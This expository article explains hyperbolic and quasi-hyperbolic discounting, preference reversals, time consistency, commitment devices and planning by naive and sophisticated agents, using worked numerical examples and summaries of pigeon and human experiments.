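# Hyperbolic discounting, preference reversals and precommitment

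## What discounting is and when a preference reverses

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer one must wait for it. Economists and psychologists use the idea to describe choices between something available soon and something better available later, such as spending and saving. People often choose the later option while both are far off, then switch to the earlier one when it is close. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) gives the example of someone who wants to start an aggressive savings plan next year but, when next year arrives, would rather wait another year. Strotz had collected similar cases in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), including a smoker who plans to quit after the weekend. He also noted that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted. Because a man could just as well have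 put his affairs in order before enlisting, Strotz read the furlough as an enticement for people who wanted to join but not immediately.

People sometimes change a plan because they learn something new, as when a worker postpones retirement after good news from the doctor. Strotz was interested in cases where everything turns out as the person expected and the plan changes anyway. Hyperbolic discounting explains these cases by the way value falls with delay, steeply at first and then more and more gradually.

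### The discount function

A discount function d(t) gives the weight that a chooser places now on a reward due after delay t. A reward available at once has full weight, so d(0) = 1. The present value of a delayed reward is its value on arrival multiplied by the weight for its delay. If d(t) is 0.8 for a delay of one week, a reward worth 10 on arrival is worth 8 a week beforehand.

The weight can fall below 1 for several reasons. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including the chance that it never comes. They reserve "time preference" for wanting satisfaction sooner rather than later. The function alone does not show how much of the discounting comes from time preference.

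Three forms of d(t) dominate the subject:

- exponential: d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1
- hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a steeper fall
- quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ: d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Under exponential discounting, each further unit of delay cuts value by the same proportion. With γ = 0.9 per day, one more day of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or next summer. Under hyperbolic discounting, the proportion shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 1 and time in days, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the first day of waiting removes half the value, the sixth removes a seventh of what remains, and the hundredth removes about 1 percent.

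The quasi-hyperbolic form adds extra discounting only between the present and the next period. It multiplies the value of every delayed reward once by β, and by δ for each period of delay. Laibson chose this form because it mimics the main property of the hyperbola and is almost as easy to work with as the exponential.

### Six now or ten a day later

Suppose a person can choose between a reward worth 6 units now and one worth 10 units a day later. The units measure what each reward is worth to the person on the day it comes. They are not dollars, because $10 may not be worth exactly ten-sixths as much to the person as $6. Let the discount function be d(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in days.

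If the smaller reward is available now, it counts as 6 and the larger one counts as 10/2 = 5, so the person takes the 6. If both rewards are five days further away, the smaller counts as 6/6 = 1 and the larger as 10/7, or about 1.43, so the person prefers to wait for the 10. The preference reverses even though the amounts and the one-day gap between the rewards are the same.

The point of the switch follows from setting the two values equal. When the smaller reward is t days away,

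6/(1 + t) = 10/(2 + t), which gives t = 0.5.

Until half a day before the smaller reward arrives, the person means to wait. In the last half-day the smaller reward is ahead.

An exponential chooser never switches. At any distance t, they compare 6γ^t with 10γ^(t+1), and the common factor γ^t cancels, leaving 6 against 10γ. However near or far the rewards are, anyone whose γ is above 0.6 waits for the 10 and anyone whose γ is below 0.6 takes the 6. Frederick and colleagues describe this as even-handedness about time, meaning that delaying two dated outcomes by the same amount should not change the preference between them.

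The quasi-hyperbolic form reproduces the reversal with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, values that Laibson (2018) also used in a lecture to build intuition. On the day the smaller reward is available, the chooser compares 6 with 0.5 × 10 = 5 and prefers the smaller reward. On any earlier day, β applies to both rewards, so the chooser compares 3 with 5 and prefers the larger one. The table compares the three kinds of chooser, with γ = 0.5 for the exponential one so that all three agree when the smaller reward is available immediately. Each cell gives the present value of the 6 and then of the 10.

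| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 and 1.43 | 0.19 and 0.16 | 3 and 5 |
| 2 | 2.00 and 2.50 | 1.50 and 1.25 | 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 3.00 and 3.33 | 3.00 and 2.50 | 3 and 5 |
| 0 | 6.00 and 5.00 | 6.00 and 5.00 | 6 and 5 |

The advantage of waiting shrinks gradually as the date approaches in the hyperbolic column, but in the quasi-hyperbolic column it stays constant until the smaller reward becomes immediate, and then disappears.

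A curved discount function does not produce a reversal in every choice. With these two rewards, a hyperbolic chooser reverses only if k is above 2/3. If k is lower, the person waits for the larger reward even on the day the smaller one is available. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser reverses if and only if δ is above 0.6 and βδ is below 0.6.

### Static and dynamic reversals

The calculation above can describe two different events. In a static reversal, a researcher asks a person two questions at a single sitting: would you take 6 now or 10 tomorrow, and would you take 6 in five days or 10 in six? The person answers "6 now" and "10 in six days". These answers don't contradict each other, because they concern different dates. In a dynamic reversal, the person chooses the 10 in advance, then switches to the 6 five days later without having learned anything new. This is the kind of reversal that breaks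 a savings plan. In their review, Frederick and colleagues pointed out that the experiments they cited for preference reversals were all static, and that researchers seemed to assume the same people would change their choices if brought back a month later.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, worked out when that assumption holds. His argument is easiest to follow with three choices made by one person:

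- Monday's immediate choice: on Monday, 6 that day or 10 on Tuesday
- Monday's advance choice: on Monday, 6 on Saturday or 10 on Sunday
- Saturday's immediate choice: on Saturday, 6 that day or 10 on Sunday

Under stationarity, a person's ranking of two dated rewards at any one moment depends only on the rewards' sizes and the time between them. Moving both dates by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the immediate choice and the advance choice made on Monday must agree. A static reversal is a violation of stationarity.

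Time invariance requires a person to make the same choice on Monday and on Saturday if the rewards and their delays, counted from the moment of choosing, are the same. The person may still treat near and far rewards very differently.

Preferences are time consistent if the option a person chooses in advance on Monday is still the one they prefer on Saturday, when the choice is immediate, with the rewards and their dates unchanged. A dynamic reversal is a failure of time consistency.

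Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third, because if two pairs of the three choices listed match, so does the remaining pair. A static reversal therefore implies a dynamic one only for a person whose preferences are time-invariant. If Monday's two answers differ, and Saturday's immediate choice is the same as Monday's immediate choice, then Saturday's choice must differ from the plan made on Monday.

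A person whose weights follow a hyperbola will not reverse a preference if those weights are tied to calendar dates rather than delays. Strotz's example was a glass of champagne on September 26. A person may give it a certain weight because the date is a certain number of months away, in which case the weight changes as the day approaches, or because it is the person's birthday, in which case the weight stays the same. In the running example, suppose that on Monday someone gives Saturday a weight of 1/6 and Sunday a weight of 1/7, as the hyperbola prescribes. If the weights are tied to dates, Sunday still has six-sevenths of Saturday's weight when Saturday comes, so the 10 counts as about 8.6 against 6 and the person waits as planned. If they are tied to delays, Sunday now has half of Saturday's weight, so the 10 counts as 5 and the person abandons the plan. Yet on Monday these two people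 would answer every question identically. Rasmusen's central point in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (2008) is that we cannot tell from the shape of the curve on any one day whether a person will be inconsistent, because that depends on whether the person measures time from the present or by the date.

A dynamic reversal can also occur without a static one. Suppose someone discounts exponentially, with γ = 0.9 on Monday and γ = 0.5 on Saturday. On Monday this person prefers the 10 to the 6 in both that day's choice and the weekend's, so there is no static reversal. On Saturday the 10 is worth only 5, so the person takes the 6 instead. A dynamic reversal is therefore not enough to establish that a discount curve is hyperbolic. Halevy suggests that one ordinary cause of such shifts is a need for cash that the person did not fully anticipate.

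### Front-end delay

Researchers test for the effect of immediacy by delaying both rewards by the same amount. This added wait is called a front-end delay, and the five days in the running example are one. In Halevy's experiment, students in Vancouver chose between a payment, either $10 or $100, and a slightly different sum a week later. The sooner payment was immediate in half of the lists of choices and came after several weeks in the other half.

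For a quasi-hyperbolic chooser, comparing choices with and without a front-end delay isolates β. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the person needs 12 tomorrow to give up 6 today, since 0.5 × 12 = 6. Five days ahead, the same person will trade 6 on one day for 6 on the next, because β applies to both amounts and cancels. The choice with the delay therefore measures δ, and the extra compensation the person demands without it measures β. The separation is less clean for a hyperbolic chooser, because the discount rate keeps falling as the front-end delay gets longer.

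A difference between the two kinds of choice shows that immediacy matters to the person, but not why. Money paid now is certain as well as immediate, as Halevy notes, while money promised for next week carries some risk. A front-end delay makes both payments risky, so some of the apparent preference for immediate money could be doubt about whether the experimenter will pay.

### Present bias and impatience

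Present bias is extra weight on whatever is immediate, measured by how far β falls below 1. It is different from impatience. The exponential chooser in the table is extremely impatient, valuing a reward half as much with each extra day of waiting, and takes the 6 at every distance. But this person always plans to take the 6, so they never break a plan. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser does reverse, even though they don't discount at all between one future day and another.

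There may be no overall answer to which of two people is more patient, because the order can change with the length of the delay. Rasmusen compares an exponential chooser, for whom a reward keeps 92 percent of its value with each year of delay, with a quasi-hyperbolic chooser who has β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96. For a reward three years away, the exponential chooser is more patient, giving it a weight of 0.78 compared with the other's 0.71. At thirty years, the quasi-hyperbolic chooser is more patient, with a weight of 0.24 compared with 0.08.

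Inconsistent preferences can also make a person wait too long. With β = 2 and δ = 0.5 in the running example, the person plans five days ahead to take the 6. When the day comes, the 10 is valued at 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10, which is more than 6, so the person puts the reward off. Strotz thought that a discount function of roughly this kind would produce a miser who keeps saving for a purchase and keeps postponing it, though he doubted that real misers work that way.

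### Where the idea came from

The exponential form entered modern economics through a five-page article by Paul Samuelson in 1937, which summed a person's satisfactions over time after weighting each by an exponential factor. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson was trying to measure utility and that the theory of choice over time was a by-product. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, but economists adopted the discounted-utility model anyway. Strotz then asked whether a person free to reconsider would stick to the plan the model recommends. He showed that only exponential discounting ensures this, and he urged attention to discount curves that overvalue the near future.

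The other two forms came from separate lines of work. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced the β-δ weights to study how one generation values the welfare of later ones, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied them to a single person in 1979. In psychology, Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, made Strotz's bowed curve part of a theory of impulsiveness. He proposed d(t) = 1/t, which is infinite at zero delay; Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur later used the version with 1 + kt in the denominator. Laibson applied the β-δ weights to household saving in 1997 and named them quasi-hyperbolic. Economists have since shortened the name, so "hyperbolic discounting" in their papers usually refers to the β-δ model, which is not hyperbolic, as Rasmusen complains.

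## Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable, and how an inconsistent agent can plan

Strotz showed that if people measure delay from the present, so that the discount curve starts again from 1 at every moment, only exponential discounting keeps their plans stable. The proof takes only a few lines if time passes in whole days.

### The proof

Suppose a smaller reward x comes in t days and a larger reward y comes one day later. The person compares x·d(t) with y·d(t+1), and prefers y when x/y is less than d(t+1)/d(t). This second ratio is the share of a reward's value that remains after one more day of delay. As the days pass, t falls, and the person repeats the comparison using the ratio for the new delay.

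1. If the ratio differs between two delays, some pair of rewards has an x/y that lies between the two values. The person prefers y at one distance and x at the other, so the ranking changes merely because time has passed.
2. For every ranking to survive, the ratio must therefore be the same at all delays. Call it γ.
3. Since d(0) = 1, it follows that d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ × γ, and in general d(t) = γ^t.

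The hyperbola with k = 1 fails at the first step because its ratio is 6/7 at a delay of five days and 1/2 at no delay. The preference between rewards of 6 and 10 reverses because 6/10 lies between those two numbers, and the same would happen with 8 and 10. With 9 and 10 the person takes the 9 at both delays, and with 4 and 10 the person waits at both.

Exponential discounting also preserves the ranking of whole streams of rewards, not just of pairs. An exponential chooser values a stream by multiplying each reward by γ^t and adding up the results. After n days, every reward still to come is n days closer, so each term has grown by the same factor, 1/γ^n. Multiplying two totals by the same positive number can't change which is larger.

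Strotz used a continuous-time model of a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. Under the best plan, a little more consumption would add the same discounted utility at every date. When the person plans again later, they measure delays from the new date, and the old plan still meets this condition only if the discount weights fall at a constant proportional rate. Strotz called this the harmony case. In his example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

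### Schedules fixed to dates

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let an agent use a different list of discount weights at every step instead of restarting the same curve each time. They proved that the agent's plans stay consistent exactly when each later list is a constant multiple of the first over the remaining dates. If the weights must also depend only on how far away a reward is, the discounting must be exponential. Without that requirement, the curve can have any shape, as long as each weight stays attached to its date.

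An agent that gives full weight to everything before step 100 and none to anything later is consistent, but one that always gives full weight to the next 100 steps is inconsistent because its window moves. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a consistent schedule with a bowed curve, called power discounting. It gives the reward at step t a weight of t^−β, where β is greater than 1 (this β is unrelated to present bias) and t counts from the agent's first step, not from the present. With β = 2, the second step has a quarter of the weight of the first, but the eleventh has 83 percent of the weight of the tenth. The agent therefore becomes more patient as it ages, yet it never abandons a plan. Theorists still use such schedules. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which analyses an idealised learning agent, extends its results to those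 that fall faster than an exponential.

A moving window can make an agent miss out on a reward entirely. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. It can cash in once, for 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it plans to wait and collect 2/3. At the second step its window includes the 3/4, so it waits again. It does the same at every later step and never collects anything. An exponential agent would choose a step and cash in when that step arrives.

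Small departures from consistency do less damage. The same paper proves that the loss, as the agent judges it at the start, can't exceed a sum of the differences between the lists of weights used at different times, so rounding errors in an exponential schedule are harmless. Game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have a moving window, yet they seldom seem seriously inconsistent. The paper explains this by noting that few strategic games have rewards arranged like those in the example.

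### Three ways to plan: the gym

An agent whose preferences will change can plan in different ways. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a study of how much an observer can infer about preferences from behaviour, Skalse and Abate (2025) define three kinds of planner and illustrate them with a gym membership. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that is worth 30. The agent can go home, for 0, either at the start or after buying. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

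At the start, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1.

Once the agent has the membership, the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

So at the start the agent wants to buy and exercise, but when the time comes to exercise, it wants to go home.

A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now and takes the first step, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. It buys the membership because the full plan is worth +1, then recalculates and goes home. By its initial valuation, this outcome is worth −1, the worst available.

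A sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it would go home after buying, which gives a payoff of −1. Going home at once gives 0, so it never buys.

A resolute agent keeps valuing everything as it did at the start. By those values, the exercise counts as −8 and the benefits as +10, so it buys, exercises and gets the +1. It may have to keep track of how long ago it made the plan, because the same situation can require different actions at different times. Naive and sophisticated agents can choose by looking only at their present situation. Whether people can be resolute simply by deciding to be is a separate question.

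Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of planner do the same thing under exponential discounting. In the gym example, an exponential agent buys a membership only if −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) is above zero. The expression in brackets is the value of going on to exercise, and it must then be positive, so the agent never leaves a membership unused.

A commitment device could give the sophisticated agent the same outcome that the resolute agent reaches without one. Valued at the start, that outcome is worth +1 instead of 0, so the sophisticated agent would pay any price below 1 for the device. One such device is a penalty of more than 1 for going home after buying. Exercising, at −1, would then be the better option, and the agent would never have to pay the penalty. The naive agent would gain 2 from the device, going from −1 to +1, but it would pay nothing for it because it already expects to exercise.

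After buying, the committed agent would still rather go home. Strotz thought people should expect such regret, because a precommitment that nobody later wanted to escape would have had no purpose. He found it harder to explain why people don't precommit more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, because people who don't know what they will want, or what opportunities will come up, also value keeping their options open.

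### Planning as a game between selves

When precommitment is impossible, the agent can look for the best plan among those it will follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. Later theorists treat it as a game with one player, or self, for each moment. Each self controls only the choice at its own moment, but cares about all the rewards still to come and discounts them from that moment. The last self's choice is easy to predict, so the self before it can take that choice as given, and so on back to the first.

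The solution is a plan that no self would want to depart from, given what the others will do. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists even when the sequence of selves never ends, as long as what happens far enough in the future counts for almost nothing.

There can be more than one equilibrium. The agent that looks only one step ahead and can cash in for 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has two. Each self prefers to wait for the larger sum if the next self will cash in, but to cash in now if the next self will wait, because anything later lies outside its window. So either the odd-numbered selves would cash in, and the agent gets 1/2 at the first step, or the even-numbered selves would, and it gets 2/3 at the second. The first self would prefer the second equilibrium and can bring it about by waiting, if the later selves also follow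 it. Lattimore and Hutter say that how successive selves would settle on one equilibrium is surprisingly understudied, and they count the problem as another reason to give an agent consistent discounting.

An agent that foresees its own present bias is still biased. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, describe each self as handing over control to the next. A naive self wrongly believes that later selves will be unbiased. A sophisticated self knows what they will do, but it still multiplies its own immediate costs by a factor b, which is equivalent to a β of 1/b. Suppose b is 2 and a task costs 1 today or 1.5 tomorrow. Today's cost feels like 2, so both agents put the task off. The sophisticated agent knows that the 1.5 will feel like 3 tomorrow, but today it still counts that cost as 1.5.

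### When foresight helps and when it makes matters worse

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, showed that the value of foresight depends on whether the cost or the reward comes first. In their example, a cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so anything later than today counts for half.

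In one version, the person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The report's benefit comes later and is the same whenever they write it. Someone without present bias writes it in the first week and misses the film worth 3. The naive person compares losing 3 now with losing half of 5 next week, and goes to the cinema. The next week they compare 5 with half of 8, and the week after that 8 with half of 13. They go each time, so in the last week they have to miss the film worth 13.

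The sophisticated person reasons backward from the last week. In week three they would put the report off, because missing the film worth 8 is worse than later missing the one worth 13, which counts as only 6.5 in advance. Waiting in week two would therefore mean missing the film worth 13, so they would write the report that week and miss the film worth 5. Knowing this, they see the first film and write the report in week two, one week late.

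In the other version, the person has a coupon for one film, so the reward is immediate. Without present bias, they would wait for the film worth 13. The naive person plans to do the same, but in week three takes the film worth 8 because the 13 counts as only 6.5. The sophisticated person foresees this. In week two, they would take the 5, because waiting would lead only to the 8, which counts as 4. So in week one, they use the coupon on the film worth 3, because waiting would lead only to the 5, which counts as 2.5.

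| | Film missed for the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

In both versions the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one, because the sophisticated person correctly expects less from waiting. Acting earlier makes them better off when the task is a chore but worse off when it is a treat.

Sophistication can also lead someone to do a chore too early. In another example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a student must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the televised sport the student would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10, and a student with no self-control problem would write the paper then. A sophisticated student with β = 1/2 sees that on Saturday they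 would put it off until Sunday, for a net value of 5, so they write it on Friday, for a net value of 9.

These losses need not shrink as the bias shrinks. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that no single reward or cost can exceed some limit, and they measure losses from a long-run point of view that weighs all periods equally. When costs are immediate, a naive person can lose almost as much as the limits allow, however close β is to 1, because they can repeat the same small mistake many times. A sophisticated person makes the mistake at most once, so their loss vanishes as β approaches 1. When rewards are immediate, the sophisticated person can have the large loss, while the naive person's loss vanishes because they give in only once. The sophisticated person expects to give in at the end, which leads them to give in one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each period before that.

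Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks of any shape, which they represent as a network of steps from a start to a goal. If the steps take effort, a sophisticated agent never spends more than b times the effort of the easiest route. It could always take the first step of that route, and it correctly predicts how much effort its later selves would then spend. If they would spend at most b times the minimum needed from there, this option seems to take at most b times the minimum total. Whatever the agent chooses instead must look at least as good. The excess effort therefore doesn't build up from step to step, as it does for a naive agent. Suppose that b is 2 and that a task takes 1 unit of effort at first, growing by half each day for ten days. The naive agent always prefers to wait until tomorrow and ends up spending about 58 units. The sophisticated agent waits a day at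 most and spends no more than 1.5 units.

When the steps have rewards, the naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best total, while the sophisticated agent's share can shrink exponentially as the number of decision points grows. These are worst cases, so they don't show which agent does better in a given task. In some tasks with costs, the sophisticated agent's total cost is even nearly b times the naive agent's.

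An agent may also know that it has a bias but misjudge its size. For tasks with costs, Kleinberg and colleagues show that overestimating the bias is fairly safe, because the agent's total cost is then at most the lowest possible total multiplied by the bias factor it believes it has. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a fully naive one.

Foresight can also make an incentive backfire. In one of their networks, again with b = 2, the first stage of a job costs 3. The agent can then finish at once at a cost of 3 more, or delay at no immediate cost and finish later at a cost of 5. For a final reward of 9, the agent does the job. It knows that if it delayed, the 5 would later feel like 10 and it would give up, so it finishes promptly. For a reward of 10, it would no longer give up after delaying, so it foresees that it would choose to delay. The whole job then seems to cost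 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, which is more than the reward, so the agent never starts. Raising the reward to 11 is enough to make it do the job.

Removing an option can help more than adding a reward. If the coupon were not valid in week three, the sophisticated person would wait for the film worth 13, because half of 13 is more than either 3 or 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, for tasks with rewards, deleting a well-chosen, arbitrarily small share of the options reduces the worst-case shortfall from exponential to polynomial in the number of decision points.

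### Is inconsistency irrational?

One argument that inconsistent preferences are irrational is that a dealer could keep taking money from someone who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this money-pump argument with preferences that run in a circle. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each upgrade. Starting with C and $100, Alex trades for B, then A, then C again, and has $97 left.

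A similar trick works on a naive hyperbolic discounter. Suppose someone with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) is due to receive 6 units on Saturday. On Monday a dealer offers to swap this for 10 units on Sunday, for a small fee, and the person agrees. On Saturday the person prefers the 6 to the 10, so they pay a second fee to reverse the swap. They end up with the original 6, less two fees. The dealer then needs a new pair of rewards to continue, because the preference between these two reverses only once, whereas the same trades can be repeated with Alex indefinitely.

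A person who foresees Saturday's offer can avoid this version of the trick. A sophisticated person refuses Monday's offer because they know they would undo the trade on Saturday. A resolute person accepts on Monday and refuses on Saturday. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a paper in economic theory, makes the related point that people whose tastes change are less exposed to combinations of trades that guarantee a loss if they don't revise their plan.

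Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose plans conflict over time, as long as the person takes the conflict into account. In his view, someone who abandons yesterday's plan is a different person today, with the discount function shifted forward. He compared successive selves to brothers in a family where the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Brothers with different favourites may undo one another's decisions, and each may pay a lawyer's fee, but that doesn't make any of them irrational.

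This defence doesn't cover naive people, who fail to take the conflict into account. Even someone who foresees the conflict may choose a sure loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person with β = 1/2 who must act in one of three periods. Acting in the first costs 1 and brings no reward, acting in the second brings 5 immediately but costs 8 later, and acting in the third brings 1 at no cost. A sophisticated person knows they would give in to temptation in the second period, so they act in the first and lose 1, which no one with consistent preferences would do.

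Whether the earlier choice is irrational depends on whether the later choice counts as the person's own. If it does, the person could have waited for the third period and failed to. If the later self counts as someone else, the third period was never available, and accepting a loss of 1 to avoid a net loss of 3 was sensible.

Treating the selves as different people also makes it hard to say which outcome is best for the person. In the gym example, the self at the start wants the exercise, but the self who would have to do it doesn't. Strotz concluded that the usual economic principle of respecting a consumer's own choices has no meaning here, though he would trust people's decisions about periods that are all at least a couple of years away. O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the long-run view because they consider present bias to be usually a self-control problem. They reject the rule that one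 outcome is better only if every self agrees, because it would let a single self block a change that nearly all the others want.

The coupon fails even that demanding test. The sophisticated person sees the film worth 3 in the first week, although all four weekly selves would have preferred to wait for the one worth 13. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the selves' position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who each choose what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The selves can't trust one another to wait because their goals differ, but all four would do better if the coupon were not valid in week three.

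## Experiments in which the choice is made at one sitting

The agents in the gym and cinema examples had stipulated discount functions, but researchers have to infer a real chooser's function from its choices. With people, they usually do this in a single session, which can reveal only static reversals.

### Measuring a discount curve

The researcher first finds the amount available now that a person values as much as a larger amount later. Noor (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model*, calls this the present equivalent. If someone is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in three months, the estimate of d(t) at three months is 80/100, or 0.8. The researcher repeats this at several delays and fits a curve to the results. The hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) has only one number to adjust, k. If $100 in ten months is worth $50 now, then 1/(1 + 10k) = 0.5, so k is 0.1 per month. The same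 curve implies present equivalents of about $91 for a delay of one month and $29 for two years, which the researcher can compare with the person's other answers.

Many experiments use a price list instead of asking for the present equivalent directly. In *Association between time preference, present-bias and physical activity*, each list had ten choices between a smaller sum and a larger, later one. The smaller sum stayed the same while the reward for waiting grew with each row. Someone who takes the smaller sum in the first six rows and the larger one after that has an indifference point between rows six and seven. Each participant completed three lists with a one-month front-end delay and three without.

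In 1987, James Mazur devised an adjusting procedure for pigeons. One key gives a little grain after a fixed delay, and another gives more grain after an adjustable delay. The adjustable delay gets longer if the bird keeps choosing the larger amount and shorter if it keeps choosing the smaller one, until it settles near the value at which the bird is indifferent between the two. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with a different fixed delay.

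This procedure can distinguish the two kinds of curve. Suppose the larger amount is three times the smaller. An exponential chooser will always accept the same extra wait for it, however long the fixed delay. For a hyperbolic chooser, with the smaller amount at delay t and the larger at delay T,

1/(1 + kt) = 3/(1 + kT), which gives T = 3t + 2/k.

Every second added to the fixed delay therefore adds three seconds to the delay the bird will accept for the larger amount. Mazur found that the accepted delay did grow faster than the fixed one.

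Manzini and Mariotti (2007) point out in *Choice Over Time* that choices between dated sums of money don't determine even an exponential discounter's discount rate. Someone with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 who values money in proportion to its amount makes the same choices as someone with γ = 0.81 who values it in proportion to the square of the amount, because 0.81^t × x² is the square of 0.9^t × x. To tell them apart, a researcher needs separate evidence about how much each person values extra money.

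The answers also depend on the form of the question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, found that people tended to choose the smaller-sooner reward but put a higher price on the larger-later one. Psychologists also call this a preference reversal, although the dates stay the same and only the task changes. A discount curve fitted to prices may therefore predict choices wrongly.

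### Pigeons that switched and pigeons that bound themselves

Ainslie (2015) traces the hyperbola to Herrnstein's 1961 finding that pigeons with two keys divided their pecks in the same proportions as the keys delivered grain. In a later experiment the grain came after a delay, and the birds' relative pecking rates were inversely proportional to the delays. If value is also inversely proportional to delay, a bird should switch from the larger-later to the smaller-sooner reward as both get closer. Ainslie and Herrnstein reported this switch in pigeons in 1981.

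Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green showed in 1972 that pigeons could commit themselves to a larger, later reward. Their birds nearly always chose a small amount of grain immediately over twice as much after a four-second delay. The experimenters then added an earlier stage with two keys, each followed by the same wait. One key led to this same choice, and the other led only to the larger, delayed amount. The birds favoured the first key when the wait was short, but shifted to the second as it grew longer.

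In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, a pigeon could peck a red key for a small amount of grain or wait a few seconds and get more. Most birds pecked the red key on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a green key earlier in the trial, which stopped the red key from lighting up. Three of the ten birds pecked the green key consistently, but not when it had no effect on the red one. These three blocked a choice they would otherwise have made seconds later, so their behaviour is closer to a dynamic conflict than anything a questionnaire can show. They need not have foreseen the temptation, because they had many trials in which to learn which peck led to more food.

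Such a switch need not be a mistake for an animal that faces the same choice repeatedly. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* argues that an agent maximising its reward per unit of time will discount hyperbolically and will switch as delays grow. In the running example, if each round takes one day of other activity plus the wait for the reward, taking the 6 after t days earns 6/(1 + t) per day, and taking the 10 a day later earns 10/(2 + t). These are exactly the hyperbolic values, so the 6 is the better choice at t = 0 and the 10 is better at t = 5. But the 6 can win only because taking it brings the next round sooner, which doesn't happen when the choice is a single question about money.

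### Thaler's questions and the first human reversals

In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of a prize of $15 now. The prizes were imaginary. The table gives the median answers to two sets of questions, one reported by Noor and the other by *Exponential discounting anomalies*, with the yearly interest rate and the k that each answer implies.

| Question set | Delay | Amount wanted | Yearly rate | k per year |
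|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 month | $20 | 345% | 4.0 |
| First | 1 year | $50 | 120% | 2.3 |
| First | 10 years | $100 | 19% | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 months | $30 | 277% | 4.0 |
| Second | 1 year | $60 | 139% | 3.0 |
| Second | 3 years | $100 | 63% | 1.9 |

Exponential discounting implies the same yearly rate at every delay, but the measured rates fall steeply as the delay grows. The answers don't fit a hyperbola either, because k also falls when it should stay constant. A hyperbola predicts that someone who wants $20 in a month instead of $15 now will want $615 in ten years, but the median answer was $100.

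All of Thaler's delays started on the day of the question, so the answers can't show whether people discount near periods more steeply than distant ones, or short periods more steeply than long ones whenever they occur. The second pattern is called subadditivity. The later sums were also larger, and people tend to discount larger sums less steeply.

Moving both rewards in time by the same amount avoids these problems, since the amounts and the interval between them stay the same. Noor cites a question, described by Ainslie and Haslam in 1992, in which most people said they would rather have a $100 cheque at once than a $200 cheque in two years, but did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, varied the delays to both rewards and found that 34 of 36 people switched from the larger-later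 to the smaller-sooner reward as the delays shrank. On this evidence, they rejected stationarity, the economic assumption they were testing, as a description of human choice.

Noor objects that an exponential discounter would give the same answers if they were short of cash today and expected to have more later. Participants are usually students, and those who most need money may be the most likely to sign up. Zauberman and Lynch asked 76 undergraduates to compare the slack in their budget today with the slack they would have in a month, on a scale from 1 (much more today) to 10 (much more in a month). The average answer was 7.

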